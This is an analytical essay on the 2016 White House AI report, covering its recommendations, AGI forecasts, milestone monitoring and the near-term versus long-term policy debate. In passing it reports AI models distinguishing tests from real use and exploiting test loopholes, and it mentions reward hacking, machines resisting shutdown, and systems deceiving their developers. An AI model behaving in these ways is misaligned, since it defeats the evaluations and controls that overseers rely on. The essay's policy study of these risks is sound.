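The 23 recommendations were not binding. They set out what agencies, companies and universities "should" do, and the first only encourages institutions to look for socially useful ways to apply AI.

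The argument for recommendation 13 was mainly economic. A company that does basic research pays the whole cost while everyone shares the benefit, so companies do too little of it. The government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015 and expected to spend $1.2 billion in 2016. Jason Furman, the president's chief economist, had said at the New York workshop that the biggest worry about AI was "that we do not have enough of it".

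In its passage on AGI, the National Science and Technology Council had called for research on longer-term capabilities and on how to manage their challenges. Recommendation 13 includes the research on capabilities but omits the research on managing their challenges. The "high-risk" research it recommends is research that may well fail, not research on danger. An agency could fully follow the recommendation by funding faster progress towards AGI and nothing on safety.

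Recommendation 19 concerns safety but includes no action for the government. It includes AAAI's idea of a new discipline but not AAAI's request for research funding, although the companion research plan also dealt with safety. Recommendation 18 is that schools and universities teach ethics, security, privacy and safety in their AI courses. This partly meets Critch's wish that machine learning researchers would learn to think like security experts.

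The council did not propose talks about races between developers, though its two international recommendations could have led to them. The State Department expected the main international issues to be privacy, the safety of self-driving vehicles and long-term employment. American officials had already discussed AI with Japan, South Korea, Germany, Poland, the United Kingdom and Italy. The list does not include China, but China belongs to the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, one of four international bodies where AI had come up. The joint research that recommendation 21 encourages might still have made races less dangerous if it reduced enmity, which increases the danger in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman.

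### What the recommendations left out

None of the recommendations would require a licence to develop advanced AI, limit how capable a system could become, or create a body responsible for AGI. The subcommittee was to keep watching for signs of progress and report to senior officials, but it had no power over developers.

The council preferred to regulate products that use AI through the agencies that already oversaw them. Officials would ask which risks the AI reduced and which it increased, and then whether existing rules covered them. For example, in August 2016 the Federal Aviation Administration began to allow widespread commercial flights by drones under 55 pounds, but only in daylight, no higher than 400 feet, within the operator's sight and not over people. It planned to relax these limits as it learned from experience how to do so safely. This method depends on a known product, a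 regulator with authority over it, and mistakes small enough to learn from, and an experimental AGI in a company's laboratory might meet none of these conditions.

Still, the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI had both advised against broad regulation, so the lack of it can't be attributed to officials ignoring safety researchers. The council reported that this was the general view among respondents. The calls for licences or compulsory disclosure came from Boeing and a few academics.

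The council also passed over some more modest requests. It did not adopt the Future of Life Institute's request that 5 percent of AI funding go to safety and related work. Of the Future of Humanity Institute's four research topics, scalable oversight and reward hacking appear in the report only in a quotation from Amodei and colleagues. The council did not discuss the other two, how to build a system that lets people switch it off and how a machine could infer what people want. AAAI was sceptical about superintelligence, but it asked the government to consider whether some settings needed limits on the speed and scale of AI, which would also have suited those who worried about superintelligence. Its response, as quoted by MIRI, pointed out that AI can make decisions faster and on a larger scale than people can monitor, as in high-speed financial trading. None of the report's 23 recommendations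 includes such limits.

### Reactions to the report

MIRI called the result "very promising". It was pleased that OSTP had acknowledged the debate about AI risk and recommended research on longer-term capabilities and their challenges. It also noted that the report discusses *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and cites a MIRI paper on the poor record of AI predictions. MIRI quoted the whole conclusion, including the line about "little impact", without objecting.

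MIRI's welcome is not very surprising, because the report favoured research and proposed no broad regulation, which was much of what MIRI had asked for. Serious treatment of AGI in a White House document, including a definition, was also useful to a small organisation whose critics associated its concerns with science fiction. But MIRI's welcome does not show that other safety researchers were satisfied.

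Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI*, a news story published the same day as the report, said that general AI was decades away and quoted the line about "little impact". It then covered policing, jobs, training for federal employees and research funding. The story omitted the council's call for some attention to superintelligence and the five safety problems. It also attributed to the report the view that AI needed no broad regulation for now. The council had presented this as the consensus of the people who responded to OSTP, though its own recommendations are consistent with it.

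### The December report on jobs

Recommendation 15 called for a second report, on automation and the economy, by the end of the year. The Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016) appeared on 20 December. It covers the effects of AI on jobs and wages, and proposes investing in AI, educating workers and strengthening support for people who lose their jobs.

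*Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* cited estimates that automation threatened between 9 and 47 percent of American jobs over the next decade or two. The estimates differ widely because the studies used different methods. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne reached the higher figure by asking experts which whole occupations AI could replace. Researchers at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development reached the lower one by looking at individual tasks, since most jobs include some that are hard to automate. By Frey and Osborne's method, low-paid workers faced the greatest risk, with 83 percent of jobs paying under $20 an hour coming under pressure, compared with 4 percent of those paying over $40.

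The December report does not use the terms "AGI", "general AI" or "superintelligence". Its covering letter calls it "unlikely" that machines would match people's broad intelligence within 20 years, whereas the October letter had said "very unlikely". The report gives no reason for the change, which may be only stylistic. It also says that AI could not yet replicate "social or general intelligence", and gives this as one reason people would keep an advantage in many jobs.

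A two-page box titled "The End of Work?" comes closest to discussing AGI. It considers the possibility that AI could replace much of human work instead of making workers more productive, since it can reproduce intelligence, which only people had before. Most of the gains might then go to a very small group, and society might need some way other than wages to distribute resources. The box describes this scenario as speculative and includes it to encourage discussion. The scenario resembles AGI as OpenAI later defined it, in terms of economically valuable work, so it partly fills the gap the October report left about machines that reach the human level and stop there.

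The box deals only with income, not with whether people could control such machines. Elsewhere, in a list of new jobs that AI might create, the Executive Office of the President noted that learning machines may need supervision so that they do not "diverge from originally intended uses". It also suggested that if AI destroyed far more jobs than earlier technologies had, the government might consider creating jobs, new support for training, a stronger safety net and other measures against inequality.

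## How far off did US officials think AGI was, and how did they plan to notice it coming?

The White House report of October 2016 contains three estimates of when AGI might arrive. In the covering letter, John Holdren and Megan Smith called it "very unlikely" that machines would match people's broad intelligence in the next 20 years. In the main text, the National Science and Technology Council put AGI at least decades away and called this the consensus of private-sector experts. According to a footnote to the same sentence, expert opinion ranges from 2030 to "centuries from now".

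These statements are hard to reconcile. 2030 was only 14 years off, so some experts expected AGI well within the letter's 20 years. The council cited no source for either the consensus or the range. JASON's scientists, who also advised the government, likewise thought AGI was distant.

The footnote's main argument is that AI researchers had long been too optimistic. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would beat people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years. Elsewhere in the report, however, the council noted that AI had improved faster since about 2010 than experts had expected.

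### The forecasts that officials had in front of them

Sixteen pages later, the council was more doubtful about forecasting. It cited a review of 50 years of technology forecasts, which found that forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. It also cited a review by Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of 95 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012. Most of them put AGI within 20 years.

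By 2016, every prediction made before 1996 that AGI would arrive within 20 years had failed, while one made in 2005 still had years to run. This record is a good reason to distrust anyone who names a date for AGI. It is also a reason to distrust the covering letter, which called AGI "very unlikely" within 20 years, because that too is a forecast more than ten years ahead.

The council's other evidence was a survey, published as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups when they expected "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The table gives each group's median answers.

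| Group | Replies | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

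The council reported that half the respondents thought human-level AI at least 50 percent likely by 2040. It left out the date for a 10 percent chance, 2022, which was then six years away. It also left out the respondents' average estimate of an 18 percent chance that such machines would be "extremely bad" for humanity, although the most-cited authors put it at 8 percent.

Toby Walsh thought the sample was unrepresentative. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), he pointed out that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts, while 72 came from a conference on AGI and were the most eager to reply. The sample's makeup affects the median, since the other three groups put even odds at about 2050 instead of 2040. It makes little difference to the early dates, because every group, including the most-cited authors, saw a 10 percent chance by 2024 or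 sooner.

Those answers do not support "very unlikely". If the probability rises steadily between the 10 and 50 percent dates, the overall medians imply a chance of about 41 percent by 2036, and the medians of the most-cited authors imply about 28 percent. But a machine that can do most jobs might still fall short of AGI as the council defined it, so AGI could come later than such a machine.

### A larger survey with a stricter definition

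Another survey ran while the White House was holding its workshops, but its results came out too late for the report. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of them (21 percent) replied in May and June 2016. This time, high-level machine intelligence meant that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 50 percent chance of this within 45 years, or by 2061, and a 10 percent chance within nine years, or by 2025.

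This definition is stricter than the council's, which required only that a machine match a person at mental tasks. Even so, the same calculation gives about a 22 percent chance of AGI by 2036.

However, the wording of the questions had a large effect. When Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about machines doing every occupation instead of every task, the date for even odds moved from 45 years away to 122, and for a 10 percent chance from nine years away to 20. This makes little sense, because machines that could do every task could also do every job. One of the survey's organisers notes in AI Impacts' *Some survey results* that the respondents asked about occupations had first estimated when AI would take over several particular jobs. Thinking about real jobs may have made them notice difficulties that people asked about "every task" overlooked.

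Respondents also gave earlier dates when asked for the year in which a given probability would be reached than when asked for the probability by a given year. Those with first degrees from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, compared with 74 for those with first degrees from North America. An official who wanted to call AGI very unlikely before 2036 could have cited the answers to the question about occupations, which put the chance at 10 percent, but would have needed a reason to prefer that question to the other.

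### Why a distant median can hide an early chance

AGI can be decades away on the median forecast and still have a real chance of arriving soon. The main forecast by Grace and colleagues gives machines a 10% chance of reaching the required level by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061, the median date. The remaining 50% covers later dates and the possibility that machines never reach that level. Moving those later dates back a thousand years would change neither the median nor the 10% chance by 2025, so the median is of very little use for judging the chance of AGI in the next decade.

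The next table gives the chance that the machines arrive before a government is ready, if it needs ten years to prepare by training specialists, funding research and negotiating with other countries. The probability is again assumed to rise steadily between the 10 and 50 percent dates.

| Work begins | Government is ready | Chance that the machines come first |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2026 | 11% |
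| 2026 | 2036 | 22% |
| 2036 | 2046 | 33% |
| 2051 | 2061 | 50% |

A government that aims to be ready by the median date therefore accepts an even chance of being too late. That risk might be tolerable for a minor problem, but much less so if being late could mean losing control of the technology. Governments prepare for floods and epidemics that are far less likely.

Many researchers doubted that early work on the dangers of advanced AI would be useful. Grace and colleagues asked researchers about the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that highly advanced AI might be dangerous. Of those who answered, 70 percent thought it pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance, but 63 percent thought that working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field. On a broader question, 48 percent wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's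 risks, and 12 percent wanted less.

Waiting would also be reasonable if officials could count on ten years' warning. The council had a plan to get some warning but did not say how much.

### The milestones and the monitoring plan

At the workshops and in other meetings, officials asked researchers how the government could tell that AGI might be approaching. The answers fell into three groups.

| Milestone | Supposed path to AGI | The council's example |
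|---|---|---|
| Broader, less structured tasks | Narrow systems gradually take on more kinds of work | A robot as good as a person at the full range of routine housecleaning |
| Unified methods | Separate AI techniques merge | One method that handles applications which used to need several |
| Solutions to specific technical problems, above all transfer learning | A breakthrough lets a system reuse what it has learned | A model trained to translate English into Spanish quickly learns to translate Chinese into French or write Russian poetry |

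The housecleaning robot would be easy to recognise, but it needs good hands and sensors as well as intelligence, so AGI, which the council had defined by mental ability, might arrive before it. Unified methods and transfer learning are closer to what AGI would require, but both come in degrees, and the council set no level at which officials should take notice.

Three recommendations turned these ideas into a plan:

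- Recommendation 10 asked the council's subcommittee on machine learning and AI to monitor the field and report regularly to senior officials, especially about milestones. It was to update the list as expert opinion changed, and to "consider" reporting to the public when appropriate.
- Recommendation 11 asked the government to monitor AI in other countries, so that it would have early warning of changes that might affect American policy.
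- Recommendation 12 asked industry to keep the government informed about its general progress, including whether it was likely to reach a milestone soon.

The council also suggested surveying experts often enough to notice changes in their views, and running prediction markets, in which people make money by forecasting correctly. Trends in patents and scientific publications might also help.

The plan went further than most governments had gone. It gave a named group of officials the job of looking for signs of AGI, and the list of milestones came from people who built AI systems. But the council did not say what anyone should do if a system reached a milestone. A report to senior officials might lead to new research money, talks with other countries or no action.

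The plan also depended on companies being open about their research. In 2016 most basic AI research came from universities and from company laboratories that regularly published their findings. The council warned that competition might make those laboratories more secretive, which would make monitoring harder and might alarm the public. Its only response was recommendation 12, which companies did not have to follow.

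### Obama's interview with Wired

President Barack Obama described a similar approach in an interview with the magazine Wired. According to MIT News, the interview appeared online on 12 October 2016, the day the White House published its report. Scott Dadich, Wired's editor-in-chief, moderated the conversation at the White House between Obama and Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab.

In the passages that MIRI quotes, Obama said that general AI was still a reasonably long way off and might never come, and that he had told his national security team to worry more about nearer-term threats. But he had spoken to people such as Elon Musk who were concerned about superintelligence, and he saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show general intelligence approaching. If the signs appeared over three or five decades, he said, "our kids, or our grandkids" would be able to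 see it coming and work out what to do.

Leaving the problem to a later generation makes sense if there are clear signs of AGI long before it arrives. Obama did not say which benchmarks would provide them. Three decades was also a generous estimate of the time available, since the most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a 10 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2024. And if an intelligence explosion followed, the officials who noticed AGI might also have to deal with superintelligence.

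### Did anyone carry out the plan?

It is unclear whether the subcommittee sent senior officials any regular reports on milestones in 2017 or 2018. Recommendation 10 left publication to the subcommittee's judgement, so such reports could have stayed inside the government, and outsiders had no dependable way to check whether anyone was doing the assigned job of watching for AGI. The officials who had written the plan had little time to start it, since a new president took office three months after it appeared.

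In 2018, researchers at OpenAI and Google showed that a model trained once on a large body of text could learn many language tasks with little extra training. This was a clear advance in transfer learning, the technical problem that researchers had mentioned to officials most often.

### What happened to the milestones

Later systems went much further than the council's example of transfer learning. A single language model can now translate between many pairs of languages and write poetry in Russian. Methods have also become more unified. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) describes general-purpose models that answer expert questions from over 100 fields, solve hard mathematics problems and carry out software tasks by themselves, which would have required separate systems in 2016.

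The same models have broadened the range of loosely defined work that one system can do on a computer. The council's example of broader tasks, a robot cleaning a bathroom, is a poor measure of this progress because a better language model does not by itself give a robot the necessary dexterity. An official who relied on that example could have missed most of the progress.

Grace and colleagues had also asked about 32 more specific milestones, which test experts' expectations more sharply. In 2016 the respondents thought it would take about 43 years for AI to routinely and autonomously prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals. Ten years later, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #196* (2026), adds that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten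 the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof does not quite meet the milestone, which also requires the AI to work alone and choose its own theorems. But the result is far harder than a typical journal article, and it came more than 30 years before the date respondents had predicted for the milestone.

### How the forecasts moved

Grace and colleagues repeated their 2016 survey in 2022 and 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy research organisation RAND, compares the later results. Language models drafted most of the review, and the researchers checked it. Other researchers surveyed machine learning researchers in late 2019, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that survey.

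| Survey year | Source | Even odds of human-level or high-level machine intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom | 2040 |
| 2016 | Grace and colleagues | 2061 |
| 2019 | *Forecasting AI Progress* | 2060 |
| 2022 | Sarma and colleagues | 2060 |
| 2023 | Sarma and colleagues | 2047 |

The 2012–13 date is not directly comparable with the later ones, because Müller and Bostrom used an easier definition. Officials who followed the council's advice to track expert opinion would have seen the date hardly change from 2016 to 2022, even as AI systems improved a great deal, and then move 13 years closer in a single year.

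Sarma and colleagues also looked at prediction markets and at models based on trends in computing power, which in early 2026 put AGI in the 2030s. They advise governments to stop arguing over a single date, plan for a range of outcomes including early arrival, and decide in advance which events should make them reconsider. Their examples include AI that can complete weeks-long software projects without help and AI taking over more than half of AI research. These are closer to usable warning signs than the 2016 milestones because each comes with a threshold and a reason to act.

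The shortest well-known forecasts of 2026 came from the AI Futures Project, a small group that studies how quickly AI might advance. In the spring, its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The group's forecasts changed little in August (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). By that they meant roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers than a team of the best human ones. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

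Most of the November change came from an estimate by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, they had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4 percent, even in their most aggressive forecast. In 2016, the researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed expected that machines would not be able to do an AI researcher's job for 80 to 124 years, depending on where the researchers had studied.

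Others thought the November forecast overestimated how fast AI would progress. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), argued that forecasters relied too heavily on tidy test problems. Internal data from OpenAI and Google showed that the tasks AI could handle in real work were much shorter than the forecasts implied, and the gap was growing.

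The covering letter's 20-year prediction runs until 2036, so events have not yet proved it wrong. If Lifland and colleagues are right, AGI will arrive most of a decade before then. If it comes in the 2030s, the prediction could be wrong or narrowly right. But the letter was overconfident even by the evidence of 2016, because respondents to the survey that the council itself cited gave AGI a substantial chance of arriving sooner.

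The council's worry about secrecy has held up better. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to produce their estimate, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the company redacted the most important evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the data was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their research. Outside evaluators still needed the companies' permission to see such evidence.

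## Would the same policies have been right whether or not the fears were justified?

The White House's second argument depended less on the date. The National Science and Technology Council held that the federal government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" whether or not fears of superintelligence were justified. If that was right, officials in 2016 could leave the disputes about AGI unsettled, because settling them would not change what they should do next.

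The claim covers only the "near-to-medium term", which the council did not define, and the word "almost" allows for exceptions, which the council did not list. The policies the council had in mind also included research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them, so pointing out that AGI safety needs research doesn't by itself refute the claim.

### The argument step by step

The council gave its reasons in a few sentences. Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

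1. AGI is at least decades away.
2. Work on present-day safety, security and privacy, with some longer-term research, is the best way to build the capacity to deal with AGI later.
3. Nothing else that AGI would require takes so long that it must start now.
4. If AGI does approach, the government will have enough warning to change course.

If all four are true, a government loses almost nothing by adopting only the policies it would want anyway.

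The council said explicitly that AGI was distant and that present-day work builds capacity, but it did not say that every other remedy could wait. It came closer to saying that warning would arrive in time, since it planned to watch for milestones and thought gradual progress plausible. Obama also told Wired that later generations would see AGI coming. However, a plan to watch for milestones does not show how early they will appear.

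The answer depends largely on unstated premises, such as how far away AGI is and how long a remedy would take. If AGI is 40 years away and a remedy takes 50, the work is already late, but if AGI is ten years away and the remedy takes two, the work can wait.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that a dangerous kind of AI may arrive more than 30 years from now, and that a government will learn ten years beforehand whether it is coming. If it arrives, it will do $100 billion of damage a year until a remedy is ready. The government can pay for the remedy now, even though the AI may never arrive, or wait and pay only if the warning comes, at the risk of finishing it after the AI arrives.

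Let *p* be the chance of the danger, *C* the cost of the remedy in billions of dollars (minus any benefits it brings today), and *L* the number of years the remedy takes. Acting early costs *C*. Waiting costs *p* × *C* on average if the remedy takes ten years or less, and *p* × (*C* + 100 × (*L* − 10)) if it takes longer.

The table compares a sceptical official, who puts the danger at 1 percent, with a worried one, who puts it at 20 percent. The higher figure is close to the average chance of an "extremely bad" outcome in Müller and Bostrom's survey. Costs are in billions of dollars.

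| Years the remedy takes | Cost of acting early | Cost of waiting at 1% | Cost of waiting at 20% | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 0.1 | 2 | Both wait |
| 15 | 10 | 5.1 | 102 | The sceptic waits and the worried official acts |
| 15 | 1 | 5.0 | 100 | Both act |
| 15 | 200 | 7 | 140 | Both wait |
| 30 | 10 | 20 | 402 | Both act |

The two officials agree in four of the five cases, although one thinks the danger 20 times as likely as the other does. They disagree about the remedy that takes 15 years and costs $10 billion. Starting it early is worthwhile for anyone who puts the probability of the danger above about 2 percent. If a remedy pays for itself by solving today's problems, both officials should start on it at once. Much work on security and privacy is probably like this, which is the best reason to take the council's claim seriously.

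The claim is harder to defend if taken literally. The council compared a world in which the fears are justified with one in which they are not, which means setting *p* at 100 percent and then at zero. The right policies then differ for every remedy in the table that takes more than ten years. The example also assumes that a country can survive and repair the damage. If the danger could kill everyone, a much smaller chance of it would justify early work.

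### Shared technical problems

Some of the work that AGI would require was already commercially useful in 2016. X, the research company formerly called Google X, told the White House that the problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* were the right ones for developers of "better and safer real-world products". The responses that MIRI quotes show that two of the Future of Humanity Institute's four research topics were also on X's list. A company that wants to sell cleaning robots would therefore pay for some of the research the institute wanted.

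The institute's other topics had weaker commercial appeal. A robot vacuum cleaner cannot foresee that its owner is about to switch it off, so its maker has little reason to study machines that resist being switched off. Methods that work on current systems might also fail on much more capable ones. If Critch was right that superintelligence needs a theory of its own, a government could do everything the council recommended for robots and cars and still lack what it needed for AGI.

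### The risk of acting too soon

Nobody in 2016 knew what an AGI would look like. Researchers told officials that there was "no clear path toward General AI", and work on the wrong design might be useless. The worried official in the example should still start the 15-year, $10 billion remedy if there is more than about a 10 percent chance that early work will be useful. Ignorance is therefore a fairly weak argument against cheap research, which can be worth funding even if much of it fails.

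It is a stronger argument against rules, because a bad rule can do harm as well as waste money. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warn that regulation can lock in categories that later make no sense. A law that labels all AI in insurance "high-risk" covers software that reads scanned forms as well as software that decides claims. They also point out that general-purpose models have separated the companies that build models from those that deploy them. Lawmakers in 2016 could hardly have written that division into a statute.

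The same researchers describe an earlier mistake in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and proposed compulsory "backdoors" that would let officials read private messages. Courts and later administrations rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

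These examples support the council against respondents who wanted licences for advanced AI, but not against those who asked only for research.

### Remedies that take a long time

The council had evidence against its unstated premise that everything else could wait. Researchers told officials that major advances in computer science had taken 15 years or more to go from the laboratory to industrial maturity. The council used this to argue for steady research funding but did not apply it to safety. At that pace, a safety method devised in 2016 would be mature in 2031 at the earliest, only five years before the end of the 20-year period in which, according to the covering letter, AGI was "very unlikely".

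International agreements can take longer still. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Enforcement was possible only because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent bottleneck. They see this as a reason not to attempt the same with AI. But a government that might one day want such an agreement would have to start talks long before it needed one, particularly if inspectors first had to invent ways of checking compliance.

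The council could reply that the international talks it recommended, though on nearer-term topics, might at least have built relationships that officials could use later.

### Would the warning come in time?

Ed Felten, who had led the group that wrote the White House report, later gave a reason to expect gradual progress. In January 2018, on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, he questioned I. J. Good's claim that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an explosion. Computing power had grown by about 60 percent a year for decades, but the strength of chess programs had risen in almost a straight line on the Elo scale, on which a player with a 100-point lead should win 64 percent of the time.

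Felten suggested that designing machines might be like chess, with diminishing returns to intelligence. If a machine's intelligence grows at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, a machine a million times as intelligent as the starting point would improve only twice as fast as one a thousand times as intelligent. Over a time *T*, intelligence would grow roughly as *T* log *T*, barely faster than a straight line. Felten found this "very plausible" but acknowledged that nobody could be sure, and put the burden of proof on those who predicted an intelligence explosion. The philosopher Thorstad (2024) likewise argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the prediction rests on poorly supported assumptions about growth.

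This makes a sudden explosion less likely, but it doesn't establish that there will be enough warning. Chess programs improved steadily, and they still passed the world champion and kept improving. Steady progress helps a government only if it can see that progress and has decided how to respond.

Competition could also shorten the warning, since rivalry might make laboratories more secretive, as the council noted. If the warning in the example falls from ten years to five, the two officials no longer agree about the eight-year remedy. Waiting would then cost an average of $3.1 billion by the sceptic's estimate and $62 billion by the worried official's, compared with $10 billion for acting early.

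A more recent problem is that tests can mislead even a government with full access. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that grew out of a 2023 intergovernmental summit, found that AI models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. Developers could therefore release a model without noticing its dangerous capabilities.

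### Bundy's praise and Hibbard's objection

Early reviewers of the White House report disagreed about whether it took AGI seriously enough. Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, thought it did. He wrote in *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"* (2017) that the council "wisely ignores" the Singularity, the prospect of machines overtaking and supplanting people. Bundy accepted that immediate action should be the same whether or not this happened, and saw no sign that the disappointing progress on AGI would improve.

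Bundy's criticisms were about nearer problems. The council had said little about the personal data that companies such as Facebook and Google collect, or about how to get explanations from machine learning systems, which doctors need before they can take responsibility for a diagnosis. Bundy also objected that AI might change the economy faster than society could adjust, causing a period of mass unemployment even if enough new jobs eventually appeared. Researchers worried about AGI made the same kind of argument about safety, that the problem may arrive before the remedy, but Bundy applied it only to jobs.

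*White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (Hibbard, 2016) took the opposite view. The council had noted that many people compared the promise of AI to the effects of mobile computing. Hibbard thought a better comparison was the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain, and suspected that officials knew this but did not want to alarm the public.

Hibbard worried more about who would own intelligent machines than about machines escaping control. Human brains are all roughly equal in intelligence, but artificial ones could vary in size as much as buildings and ships do. Rich people could buy more intelligence and use it to become richer. Eventually most people would not understand the languages in which the most intelligent minds discussed policy, and would have no say in it. Hibbard therefore wanted compulsory disclosure. The White House had recommended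 much less, mainly transparency about decisions by state and local systems that received federal money.

Hibbard did not mention the claim that the same policies would be right either way, but the essay implies that it is false, because it attributes weak recommendations to a low estimate of AI's effects. The council could reply that compulsory disclosure makes sense whether or not the fears are justified. Hibbard's own example of why it is necessary was Volkswagen, which used secret software to cheat on emissions tests, and that has nothing to do with superintelligence. This reply would defend the claim, but it would also concede that the council should have recommended compulsory disclosure, which it did not do.

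This argument would not work for Hibbard's other proposal, a worldwide search for powerful AI systems like the one for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The expense would be hard to justify if AI were only as important as the mobile phone.

### The near-term and long-term camps

By 2016 people who worried about AI had begun to divide into those concerned with present systems and those concerned with superintelligence. Six days before the White House published its report, Baum (2016) argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that people didn't have to choose between these concerns, since some actions would address both threats. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the camps "presentists" and "futurists" and proposed a different division, between people who pursue AI for its intellectual interest and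 people who care about its effects on society. Baum thought the second group could work together on changing researchers' norms, on safer designs and on policy.

Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh reached a similar conclusion in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), which calls it a mistake to see the two sets of issues as disconnected. *Bridging the Gap* (2021), by Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, borrows from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same measure for different reasons. For example, one person might vote for a bill requiring audits of AI systems because they want to expose discrimination, and another because they want to detect systems that deceive their developers.

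In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) questioned the labels "near-term" and "long-term". A present-day use of AI can have consequences that last for generations, and systems can become far more capable without reaching AGI. In their view, the White House report implicitly equated "long-term concerns" with AGI. That leaves out intermediate systems, whose dangers might call for new policies well before any superintelligence existed.

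Most of this work shows that the camps share interests. The same-policies claim is stronger, because it is true only if the shared measures are nearly everything either camp should want in the near to medium term.

A better test came in 2025, when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an essay with members of the AI Futures Project, who expected superintelligence much sooner. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* lists a good deal that they agreed on:

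- Governments should build the expertise to track AI.
- Independent auditors should examine advanced systems, and whistleblowers should have stronger protection.
- Researchers had not solved alignment, and work on it deserved investment.
- Very rapid progress in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it.

They still disagreed about whether present methods would keep working as AI advanced. Narayanan and Kapoor expected that methods of controlling AI without relying on alignment would remain useful. The others agreed for weaker systems but expected such methods to fail as AI became increasingly superhuman. Critch had expected much the same in 2016.

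Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, defended a version of the council's argument that did not assume AGI was distant. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he took the prospect of superintelligence seriously but thought most proposals for governing it were premature. He preferred measures that would help in many possible futures, since much of what reduces catastrophic risk also makes ordinary products more reliable.

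### Where the policies part

Narayanan and Kapoor also identify measures that would help in one future and do harm in another. If AI develops like earlier technologies, they want governments to encourage competition, let developers publish their models openly, and divide oversight among several regulators. They accept that these measures could make a superintelligence harder to control. Someone who expects superintelligence may want only a few organisations to have powerful AI, so that governments can watch them. A government can't fully do both, and has to choose well before it knows which future it faces.

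The AI Futures Project's proposal, which Axios reported in *First look* (2026), is a clearer case. In July 2026 the group called for delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more open, and spreading power across more companies and countries. Greater openness might be worthwhile even if the danger did not exist, but years of slower research would then be a very large sacrifice.

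Policymakers can look for measures that avoid such conflicts. CFG's *AI Preparedness* identifies twenty policy options for Europe that do well in all five of its scenarios, which range from a market dominated by a few companies to an arms race between the United States and China. Useful common policies therefore exist, but they may not be enough, and CFG itself holds that each scenario requires different responses.

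In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan reported that they had not yet seen concrete federal action even on measures that both camps supported, such as transparency and auditing.

### The evidence dilemma

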